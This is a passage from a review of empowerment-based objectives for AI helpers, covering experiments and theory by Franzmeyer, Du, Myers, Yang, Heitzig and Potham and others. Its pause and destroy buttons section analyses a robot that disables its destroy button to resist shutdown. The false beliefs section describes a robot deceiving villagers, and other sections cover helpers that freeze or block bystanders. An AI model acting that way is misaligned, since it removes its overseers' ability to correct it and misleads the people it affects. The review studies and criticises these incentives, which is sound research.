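Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) defend this approach in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* by arguing that agents with very different goals tend to share subgoals, such as gaining resources and surviving. Being able to reach many future states may be the most general of these subgoals. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor that leads to one room and a corridor that leads to three, and each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it wants. The second corridor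 is the right choice three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain symmetries, the action that keeps more futures open is optimal for most reward functions.

AI safety researchers usually treat that result as a warning, because it implies that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to gather power for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use it to design agents that help others. If more options help with almost any goal, a helper can support people whose goals are vague or even contradictory by giving them more options. But the argument is about averages, so it doesn't show that more options would help a person who wants only the one room at the end of the first corridor.

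### Measuring options in bits

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a reward that would work anywhere, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. They noticed that many of the things animals and people seek increase what they can do. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move about, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Similarly, strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly when players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

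To put a number on this, Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication line. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it by perceiving the result. Empowerment is the capacity of the line, meaning the most information it could carry:

E(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s).

Here s is the current state, A₁…Aₙ are the next n actions, Sₙ is what the agent perceives after them, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. The mutual information I(X ; Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart.

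Take a woman in a room, and count the places where she could be after one move, including the room itself:

- If the room has no working exit, there is one place, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- With one exit there are two places, which gives 1 bit.
- With four exits to four different places there are five, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.
- If two of the four exits lead to the same corridor, there are four places, which gives 2 bits.

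An unreliable exit adds less empowerment. If the room's only door sticks half the time, her empowerment is 0.32 bits, because finding her still in the room doesn't show whether she tried to leave.

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the future under the policy she actually follows, rather than the maximum over all possible policies. If the woman in the room with four exits chooses evenly among her five options, it is again 2.32 bits. If she goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten and spreads the remaining tenth evenly over the other four options, it falls to 0.67 bits. If she always goes to the kitchen, it is zero, even though all four doors still open. Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate, since a helper can learn it from ordinary behaviour, but it is low for someone who knows exactly what she wants.

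### From one's own power to another's

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate an agent on its own behalf. An agent with only that motive would protect its own freedom of action but have no reason to help anyone.

In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton adapted the measure for companions, computer game characters that support a human player. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) explains that this "coupled empowerment" combines the player's empowerment, the companion's own, and the companion's influence on the player. Of the three, only the player's empowerment resembles a care-like drive. The companion's influence could be great whether it can rescue the player or trap them.

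In 2017, Salge and Daniel Polani replaced the companion's influence on the human with the human's influence on the robot. They proposed the resulting combination as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Its three parts correspond roughly to the laws: the human's empowerment, which killing or imprisoning them would destroy; the human's influence on the robot, which lets them direct it; and the robot's own empowerment, which it loses if it breaks. The main attraction of the substitute is that it needs no verbal definition of harm.

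Du and colleagues then built helpers and tested them with people. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, keeps whatever general reward the helper needs, such as a penalty for collisions, and adds the human's empowerment with a weight c:

R = R_original + c·E_human.

Suppose heavy objects block a hallway, and a robot could either carry someone past them or move them out of the way. The added term favours moving them, because the person can then go where she likes. Carrying her would take her to one place and leave her passive.

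The first test used a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. With four blocks around a person in the centre, the helper enabled the person to reach the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A helper that inferred the goal from the person's movements was faster, at 2.57 steps, when it considered only two possible goals and one was correct. When it considered every space a possible goal, it succeeded in only half the trials. It sometimes moved a block onto the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues.

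Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Computing channel capacity was too slow for live play, so as a rough substitute Du and colleagues simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts with a copilot that had been given a bonus for keeping this variation high, and in 17% with one that had not. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft. Players also rated their control higher with that copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

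When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering scores higher on the measure because a hovering craft can still go anywhere, unlike one on the ground.

### Counting another agent's choices

To calculate another agent's empowerment, a helper must know what actions that agent could take and have a simulator to try them in. Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced empowerment with three measures of choice that a helper can, in principle, estimate by watching the agent it helps, which they call the leader.

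1. Discrete choice is the number of states that the recipient could be in after n steps.
2. Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, H(Sₙ | s), which also takes account of how likely each state is. It can never exceed the logarithm of discrete choice.
3. Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's next action, H(π(a|s)). It equals entropic choice at n = 1 if every action leads to a different state.

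The woman who goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten has a discrete choice of 5, and both her entropic choice and her immediate choice are 0.67 bits. In a world without chance, entropic choice equals the mutual information between her actions and the result. The two can differ greatly when chance affects the result. For example, someone on ice may slide in any direction whatever she does, so her entropic choice is high even though her actions have little influence.

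Applying these measures to two agents raises a further problem. The state of the environment includes the helper's position as well as the recipient's, so a helper could raise the entropy of future states by wandering about. Imagine a recipient locked in a cell while the helper moves at random among four places. The future state has an entropy of 2 bits, all of it due to the helper. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the estimate on the helper's own actions:

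EC = H(Sₙ | helper's actions, s).

Conditioning on the helper's actions keeps its wandering from adding to the measure of the recipient's choice, so the locked recipient correctly gets 0 bits. The helper receives this measure as its reward at each step and learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards.

The first experiments took place on a small grid. The recipient had already learned to head for an apple, and the helper got no reward when the recipient ate it. In the door scenario, a door stood between the recipient and the apple and opened only while the helper stood on a switch. Franzmeyer and colleagues varied the horizon n, the number of steps ahead over which they counted choices, and the helper's discount factor γ. With longer horizons and a higher discount factor, the helper went to the switch and stayed there, and the recipient got its apple. With short horizons and a low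 discount factor, the helper did nothing useful.

### How a short horizon blocks the way

In the dead-end scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The recipient needed no help, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a high discount factor, the helper stayed out of the way when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short it stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the recipient from the apple.

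The fault comes from scoring places over a short horizon. At n = 1, a recipient in open space has five options, since it can move in four directions or stay. Inside a corridor it has three, and at the far end only two. A corridor therefore scores poorly, whatever it contains. The high discount factor made the fault worse by giving weight to the recipient's choice at later steps, which gave the helper a reason to guard the entrance.

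With a horizon of n = 12, effectively unlimited on a grid this small, the recipient has time to leave the corridor and reach everywhere else. Entering the corridor therefore barely reduces its choices, while a blocked entrance removes the corridor from the places it can reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that a long enough horizon and a high enough discount factor prevent the failure. They also tested Assistance via Empowerment on the same grids at horizons from 1 to 12, and the helper both opened the door and left the corridor clear only at a horizon of 2. They suspect that the method's variance measure also reflects the helper's own empowerment.

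A longer horizon works here because the recipient can leave the corridor again. It would not make the Lunar Lander copilot land, because landing ends the game.

### Foraging and tag

Longer horizons require a lot of computation in larger environments, so the later experiments used immediate choice. In the foraging task, two agents collected an apple by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a pair of agents that shared the reward, then froze one as the recipient and gave it a new partner whose only reward was the recipient's immediate choice. This partner helped the recipient about as much as one trained on the recipient's own reward.

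In Tag, three adversaries chase the recipient through continuous space. Three helpers can get in the adversaries' way, and neither the adversaries nor the recipient can see them. Helpers with the choice reward learned to shield the recipient. The adversaries caught it less often than when it had no helpers, helpers that acted at random, or helpers trained on the recipient's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think the choice reward did better because it changes at every step, whereas the recipient's own reward changes mainly when an adversary catches it.

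They also checked whether choice goes with success, by comparing situations in which the recipient did badly and well. Choice is given as a percentage of its maximum:

| Task | Recipient's situation | Immediate choice | Recipient's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Random partner | 19.1% | 4.0% of maximum |
| Foraging | Cooperative partner | 55.3% | 94.3% of maximum |
| Tag | Low performance | 26.9% | −7.55 |
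| Tag | High performance | 56.7% | −2.11 |

In foraging, a recipient has little choice while it waits at an apple for a partner, and much more when it is free to approach several apples. A partner that helps collect the apple ends the wait and so gives the recipient more choice. In another test, which involved no movement, a helper divided three kinds of resource between two consumers that each wanted only two of the kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time with a random helper, and about 8% of the time with either a helper rewarded for giving them more choice or one trained on their rewards.

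These results are impressive for a reward that contains no information about what the recipient wants. But in foraging and tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the choice reward directly from the recipient's policy, to separate the method's performance from that of an estimator. The experiments therefore do not establish that a helper could succeed using observation alone. Immediate choice is also a problematic reward because it is high when the recipient's next action is hard to predict. A helper could raise it by opening a second good option, or by spoiling the best one until it looks no better than the rest. In foraging, the recipient's reward rose along with its choice, so the helper evidently did not spoil the best option there.

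### Making the objective scale

Each of the methods so far depends on counting or simulating future states, or on having the recipient's policy. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the objective practical for larger environments by using effective empowerment and learning to estimate it from experience. The helper maximises

E = Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ),

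where aₜ is the human's action and s⁺ is a state at a randomly chosen later time. Because the sum runs over the whole interaction, the helper has a reason to act now so that the human will have influence later.

The estimate comes from contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to tell the future that really followed a moment from futures taken from other moments. Myers and colleagues train two predictors of this kind. One has access to the state, the helper's action and the human's action. The other has everything except the human's action. The difference between their outputs estimates

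log [P(future | state, human's action) / P(future | state)],

and this is the helper's reward. If a certain future has a probability of 0.2 in general and 0.8 once the human's action is known, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 2 bits. The helper thus earns reward when the human's actions make a difference to what happens next. It needs no list of goals and no simulator, although it does have to observe what the human does.

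On the grid with movable blocks, the new method and Assistance via Empowerment performed equally well with two blocks. With five, seven or ten, the older method did worse than a random helper, while the new one did much better. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitated human play took the human's part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the new helper, 69.3 with a random one, 39.2 with one that inferred the human's reward, and 5.1 with Assistance via Empowerment. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new helper had a smaller advantage over the random one, with scores of 8.4 and 6.0. There it learned to wait until the human had put an onion into an empty pot and then add another, although a second pot was nearly full. A helper aiming only to finish a dish might have filled the second pot.

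Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. If the helper looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e)·J,

where J is the average reward that people obtain and β measures how reliably they choose better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that people can reach every state and that their possible goals are spread uniformly over all the states of the world. The second assumption is doubtful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that people care whether a room is clean and have no interest in the position of each speck of dust. A theorem that averages over all possible goals gives most of its weight to goals that nobody has.

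### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. These assistants often write a long block based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. The researchers reasoned that routine code is predictable, so typing it gives a programmer little influence over the result. An assistant should therefore write that code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

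Their method, Empower, needs only existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely each piece of the real continuation was. It keeps the longest stretch from the cut whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. For example, if the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running product goes from 0.99 to 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

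The training data was 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution by Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. In the main experiment, the same model also played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added a few words of its own code, for up to 50 rounds per problem. In a second version, the larger Llama 3.3 70B from Meta wrote the attempted solutions and played the programmer. The measure of success was the share of 554 new problems for which the finished program passed every test.

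Ellis and colleagues put the average gain over a fine-tuned baseline at 192%. Their detailed results give a more modest picture. The baseline in this table is an assistant that they trained to write the next 20 tokens, or word fragments, regardless of how predictable these were:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned baseline | Untrained | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
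| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 151% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 107% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 191% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 72% |

Empower came first in every row, but only one pairing had a gain close to 192%, and the six gains average a little over 100%. The baseline in that pairing was also weak because fine-tuning had made the assistant much worse. Compared with the untrained assistant, the gain was 66%.

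Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One used Empower with a far looser threshold, and the other was an untrained model whose suggestions Ellis and colleagues capped at 20 tokens. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Ratings of the suggestions' relevance did not differ significantly. All the problems in the simulation and the study came from competitive programming or resembled it, and the assistants were small models that completed a line or two at a time.

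The link to empowerment is loose. Ellis and colleagues show that the predictability of the next piece of text limits how much influence the programmer can have by writing it, and they estimate that limit from a single example. The training doesn't measure whether the programmer has more influence afterwards. Empower teaches an assistant a considerate habit by imitation, whereas Myers and colleagues reward their helper for the human's influence itself, so only their helper's objective includes something about the recipient.

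### Are options good for people?

The main objection to all these methods is that having options is not the same as doing well. Many of the things people want most involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want a helper to discourage them from having a child for that reason. Similarly, a gambler who has sworn off betting might ask a helper to keep him out of the casino. Doing so would serve both his considered wishes and his welfare, but a helper that maximised the number of places he could go would refuse.

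Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that a robot that maximises a person's empowerment can leave them unable to reach their goals. In their example, the robot chooses between two settings for a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. In the first setting, the person cannot reach any of the goals, but at each step can flip one of seven switches that affect nothing they care about, or flip none. That gives eight choices per step, so the person's empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the second, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, so their empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The robot therefore picks the first setting, and adding switches widens the gap in empowerment without limit. Klyubin and colleagues had similarly noticed in 2005 that an agent that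 lives in the dark but can produce a flash and see it would keep that ability, however useless.

Effective empowerment can avoid this problem. People who pursue their goals have no reason to touch the switches, so under their actual behaviour the first setting gives 0 bits, while the second gives 2 bits if each of the four goals is equally common. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe another failure that affects any measure of this kind. Suppose a device has two commands, used equally often, each of which gives the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If someone swaps the results, an observer can still infer the command from the result as well as before, so the mutual information stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. A person who noticed the swap could adapt, but the helper's reward would give it no reason to prefer the working device.

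Even without useless switches or swapped controls, empowerment is an imperfect guide to how attainable goals are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises as the goals become more attainable. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

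There are two good replies to the objection. The first is that control over one's circumstances is part of doing well for most people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more. The second is that a helper can have other aims besides maximising options. The Lunar Lander copilot was useful when the weight on empowerment was small, but not when it was large. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, because their goal-inferring helper got stuck when a block was on the person's goal. It could have switched to empowerment and moved the block.

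Both replies defend empowerment as a default for a helper that knows little about its recipient, but the case for it weakens as the helper learns more. A copilot that can tell the player is trying to land should help with the landing instead of hovering. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how a helper can increase one person's empowerment by reducing a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals people could attain and aim to distribute it fairly among them. Having more options can also make it harder to choose.

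The time at which a helper's designers measure power also matters. Kleiman-Weiner's model of care concerns the time after the carer has gone, whereas the experiments above measure power while the helper is there. In the door scenario, the recipient's extra choice lasts only as long as the helper stands on the switch, so the reward would favour a helper that stands there for ever over one that shows the recipient how to work the door. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, raises a similar concern that training for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term power.

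In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for habits that support users' agency, such as guiding a student towards an answer without giving it away, and leaving important decisions to the user. Overall, the models gave low to moderate support. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting a user's unusual values, so support for agency does not seem to be a single trait. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that some users would prefer a lower-scoring assistant. For example, someone who knows that their question is ambiguous may want the best available answer at once rather than a clarifying question.

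## Bystanders and fairer measures of human power

Each helper in the previous section served one recipient, and its reward didn't include effects on anyone else. Suppose a hospital robot clears a corridor for a nurse by pushing equipment against a patient's door. The nurse can now reach more places, so the robot earns a higher reward, even though the patient can no longer get out. The patient is a bystander, someone the robot affects but does not serve.

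*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) demonstrated this effect in simulated grids. Its 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, compares a helper that maximises the user's empowerment with one that serves the user's goal.

### When a helper disempowers a bystander

Their definition compares two helpers in the same world. For a helper with policy π, let J_B(π) be the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. The disempowerment that the helper causes is

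D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π),

where π_ref is the policy of a reference helper. If D_B is positive, the bystander would have had more influence with the reference helper.

The experiments measure disempowerment against a reference helper that acts at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained helper leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a helper that moved boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander. It would not count if the reference helper did nothing. The definition therefore does not distinguish injuring someone from failing to rescue them.

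Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which disempowerment must occur. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference helper, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained helper takes such actions, with later ones discounted, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained helper does differently. If ηδ > ε, the bystander loses overall. For example, ten extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits outweigh gains of up to 2 bits elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up the bystander's gains and losses, and it does not use the user's gain. But the user's gain explains why a helper would learn such actions, since it raises the helper's reward and the bystander's loss does not reduce that reward.

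### Blocking and freezing

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander plan routes to their own goals, and whenever one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. One kind of helper earns reward for the user's empowerment over three steps, and the other for serving the user's goal. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the trained helper disempowered the bystander:

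| What the helper can do | Empowerment reward | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points, and the two rewards differ significantly only in the last two rows. With the empowerment reward, the more capable helper, which could move any box, disempowered fewer bystanders than one that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the way. These rates come from layouts in which the program boxes the user in at the start, so they are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders.

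The helpers got in the way by different means. One helper, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. This happened only with the empowerment reward. Another helper rearranged the boxes to form a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way.

Some helpers could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Those given the goal reward did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements were noise to a helper pursuing the user's goal, and that freezing removed the noise. The helper probably wasn't guessing the goal wrongly, because according to the appendix it could observe the goal. The empowering helper had less reason to freeze the bystander because it calculated the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the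 bystander moved at random. If this explanation is right, the bystander stayed free because of a simplification in the calculation, and a helper with a more accurate model of the bystander might start freezing it.

An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which the user and bystander had to pick up a key before entering a goal. The ordinary empowerment reward disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward than before, but the user earned significantly less. The method requires the helper to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. It also permits severe sacrifices, because if the user gains 2 bits and the bystander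 loses 1, the sum rises even if the bystander is left with no choices.

### Measuring power by attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham designed an objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that resists such trades and replaces empowerment with the capability to attain goals. The robot never guesses which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how the person would act under each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham build the objective in four steps, using axioms, which are conditions they think a good measure should meet.

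The first step measures a person's capability to attain one goal. A goal g is a set of states of the world, and the capability C is 1 if the present state is in that set. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ · (expected value of C in the next state),

or 0 if the episode has ended. C is thus the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. At γ = 0.99, a goal that a person has an 80% chance of reaching in exactly three steps, and no other chance of reaching, has C = 0.99³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.78. The axioms leave several formulas open here, and Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest.

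The second step combines the capabilities into individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the possible goals. The axioms settle this form more firmly. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and delaying all goals equally must not change which situation ranks higher. Power in two independent situations must add up. A further axiom favours reliability: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. This forces ζ to be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

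Suppose a woman is at a railway station and only her possible destinations count as goals. If two trains to different destinations are certain to arrive, her power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. If there are four such trains, each with a 50% chance of arriving, her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Raising that chance to 90% gives log₂(4 × 0.9²) ≈ 1.70 bits. With ζ = 1 instead of 2, four trains with a 50% chance of arriving would give her 1 bit, the same as two certain ones.

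By this measure, the useless switches in the previous section's example give a person no power. But the correction depends on the list of goals. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider making every state a goal, so that designers don't have to choose. Every pattern of the switches would then be a goal, and the useless switches would again count as power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising the capability measure can game the choice of goals, and they leave a fix to another manuscript.

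### Protecting the least powerful

The third step combines the power of everyone present:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. The axioms treat everyone alike and require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, so long as the order does not reverse. They also require that adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing, because Heitzig and Potham's main concern is disempowerment.

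If ξ = 1 and a user and a bystander each have 1 bit, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If a helper then gives the user 2 more bits and takes the bystander's only one, the sum becomes ⅛ + 1 = 1.125, and P falls to about −0.17. No gain for the user could make up for the loss, because the bystander's term alone is already 1. The same trade would have increased the joint reward.

The protection weakens in a larger group. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them loses that bit and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so P improves. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others cannot outweigh the loss of someone's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To keep gains to a million others from outweighing that loss, ξ would have to be about 20, and the measure would then respond to little except the power of the worst off.

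The fourth step looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ],

where P_t is aggregate power t steps from now, γ_r is the robot's discount factor, and E averages over possible futures. A larger η discourages the robot from sacrificing one period for another, and a larger ρ discourages it from taking risks. At this step the axioms also allow formulas that are neutral towards inequality over time, or even favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse form because they want the robot to behave that way, so its fairness between periods is a value judgement that they put in by hand.

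The robot then more often chooses actions that are expected to lead to a higher L, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because they expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham prove several results for toy models with one person. In one, the robot offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the one they intend, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, the formula gives 19 options, but the person would pick the intended one only 53% of the time, so the menu is poorly suited to human limits. At ζ = 10, the robot would offer two options and the person would choose correctly 95% of the time.

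The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person choosing between two commands gives the wrong one 10% of the time, discounts each step at 0.99, and has to start again if the answers disagree. Their capability to get what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best procedure therefore has two rounds, the order and one confirmation. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), discounted delay slightly differently and found three rounds best, so the exact number should not be taken too seriously.

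Binding commitments help people because people can plan around them. For example, a person may want either task A or task B from a robot with two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and promises to obey, a person who presses the right one has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the robot performs A without asking, they have 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled and the person has to guess, they have log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that a fully maximising robot with a perfectly rational partner does best to commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway.

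The 2025 paper contains the only learning experiment with this approach. A robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment could not test fairness because the grid held only one person. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

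### Pause and destroy buttons

An empowering robot also has a reason to keep itself running. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person has x bits of power without the robot's help and y bits with it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, since the person can choose whether to use it, and a working destroy button adds another. At each step, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q. The person loses the robot's help temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the value of its help, y − x, is too large.

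In their numerical example, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the robot allows pausing if p is below about 1 in 11. This threshold looks far too generous. The proof scores y bits of power as −y^α, where α is a negative constant, but the definition of L calls for −2^(αy). With ξ = η = 1, the definition implies that enabling the pause button beats disabling both buttons only if

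γ_r · p · (2^(y−x) − 1) < 1.

A robot that adds 10 bits would then allow pausing only if it expected the person to pause it in fewer than about 1 step in 1,000, and this tolerance shrinks rapidly as the robot becomes more useful. Under the same correction, even a robot whose help is worthless would disable the destroy button if it expected the person to use it in more than about 1 step in 200. Destroying the robot would take away the person's choice about pausing it, which the measure counts as power.

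Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot resists only when doing so increases aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. This reply holds only if the robot estimates human power correctly. But people are especially likely to want to destroy a robot when they think its judgement has gone wrong, and a robot that overestimates its own usefulness has more reason to resist them. Heitzig and Potham themselves expect the measure to miss things, which is why they chose not to maximise it fully. An attempt to destroy the robot also teaches it nothing about what people want, because it forms no beliefs about their actual goals. In the off-switch game, discussed in the next section, such an attempt can be evidence of what people want.

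As a safeguard, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might become corrupted and start reducing human power. A destroy button would be more valuable to people in such a model, but they do not work out whether the robot would leave it enabled.

### False beliefs

Heitzig and Potham offer their other predictions as conjectures, without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow useful social norms, usually divide resources equally, and withhold the means of self-harm from someone likely to use them. It might also gain power by accident, for instance through research that only it can understand.

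They also suspect it might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose villagers overfish a lake because each expects the others to do so. A robot could tell each of them that the others are fishing less. If they believed it and fished less themselves, the fish would recover and everyone could attain more of their goals.

Heitzig and Potham defend this in the same way, arguing that the robot would deceive people only if that increased their power. Here the weakness is in the measure itself, which counts knowing the truth only insofar as it affects people's chances of attaining goals. In Darwall's terms, the robot would look after the villagers' good without respecting them. The deception could also backfire, because villagers who discovered it by talking to each other might ignore the robot's honest advice. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe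 about others and what the robot's model predicts. That would discourage lying and give the robot a reason to share what it knows.

### Who counts

The measure gives every human equal weight and leaves out animals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it will run into disputes about who counts as human and about population ethics, which concerns how to compare worlds with different people in them. The formula for P already has one such problem, because each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers P unless that person has unlimited power. For example, one person with 2 bits gives P = 2, but two people with 2 bits each give P = 1.

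This does no harm if the designers fix the list of people in advance, because someone who dies stays on the list and their lost power counts against the robot. If the list can change, the robot has a reason to prevent births. If the list also drops people who die, a death can look like an improvement.

Equal weights also fit poorly with care for a particular person, since a carer normally does more for the person in their charge than for strangers. Heitzig and Potham mention a way to combine the two, in which the robot would assist its own user, but only through actions that it expects not to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. The measure would then limit the robot's actions to protect bystanders, and the robot would have to learn from its user what help to give.

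## Learning what another wants: inverse reward methods and assistance games

A helper that serves one person has to find out what that person wants, but few people could write their wants down as a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They aimed both to teach machines skills by demonstration and to work out what natural systems are optimising. They also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly distinguishes the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

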